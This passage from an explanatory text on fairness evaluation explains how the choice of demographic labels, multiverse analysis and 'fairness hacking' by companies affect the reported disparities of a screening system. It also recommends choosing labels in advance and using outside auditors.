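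Exclusions can change the result, so the evaluator should also report how the system treated the people she left out. If the screener selected 30% of the 150 excluded applicants and 44% of the rest, readers would want to know who the excluded applicants were.

What she can claim depends on how far the labels agree:

| Pattern | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The labels agree | 17 points by culture, 15 by occupation | The screener selects fewer lower-class applicants under both meanings of class |
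| They partly agree | 20 points by culture, 12 by occupation | The disparity runs in the same direction under both meanings, but its size depends on the label |
| They conflict | 13 points by culture, 0 by occupation | The screener selects fewer people with low cultural capital, which is not a finding about class in general |

Two labels that classify 80% of people the same way will often show similar disparities even if the system responds to only one of them, so similar results are limited evidence that it responds to both. Measuring the disparity under each label within the groups defined by the other can help the evaluator tell whether the system responds to one label or both. If she finds no disparity under either label, she can say only that she found none larger than her margin of error under those two meanings of class.

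### Whether more labels make it easier to cheat

A well-supported objection is that asking for several labels makes the selective reporting described earlier even easier. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They evaluated the same predictions from each version in 28 ways, varying whether they compared White people with everyone else or kept racial groups separate, whether they dropped small groups, and which part of the population they used.

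The fairness score was the largest difference in error rates between any two groups, from 0 (no difference) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model scored 0.64 with all the groups kept separate and all the test data included, but 0 under another method.

Part of this spread is probably noise. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, so its error rate may depend on a few people, and the score reflects only the two groups that differ most. A company could still publish the score of 0 without inventing any data.

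Companies can also choose among measures of fairness. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) tested a model of healthcare use with 12 such measures. Four indicated bias against White people and eight against Black people.

Simson and colleagues propose publishing the results of every reasonable combination of choices, which they call a *multiverse analysis*. This prevents a company from hiding the bad results, but readers may overlook them among the others. For example, if one label fits the suspected harm and shows a 20-point disparity, while nine others show none, a reader may conclude that the system is mostly fair.

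Adding labels can make a real disparity statistically insignificant, even in a report that includes every result. *Fairness Hacking* considered 134 attributes of the people in its data. Testing that many requires a stricter standard of significance, which widened the confidence interval for the racial disparity until it included zero on two of the measures. A company could exploit this by adding labels that nobody expects to matter.

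Selective reporting can also make a system look worse than it is. If a system has no disparity under any of ten unrelated labels, a critic who tests all ten at the 5% level still has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

The evaluator should choose a small number of labels in advance, test the main one at the usual significance level, and report the result for the comparison label whatever it is. Two or three labels are probably enough for one harm, since each additional binary label doubles the number of cells and leaves fewer people in each.

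A dishonest company could still run the evaluation in private, pick the labels it likes and then announce them as if it had chosen them beforehand. This would be harder if an outside auditor chose the labels and tested the system on people or profiles that the company had not seen.
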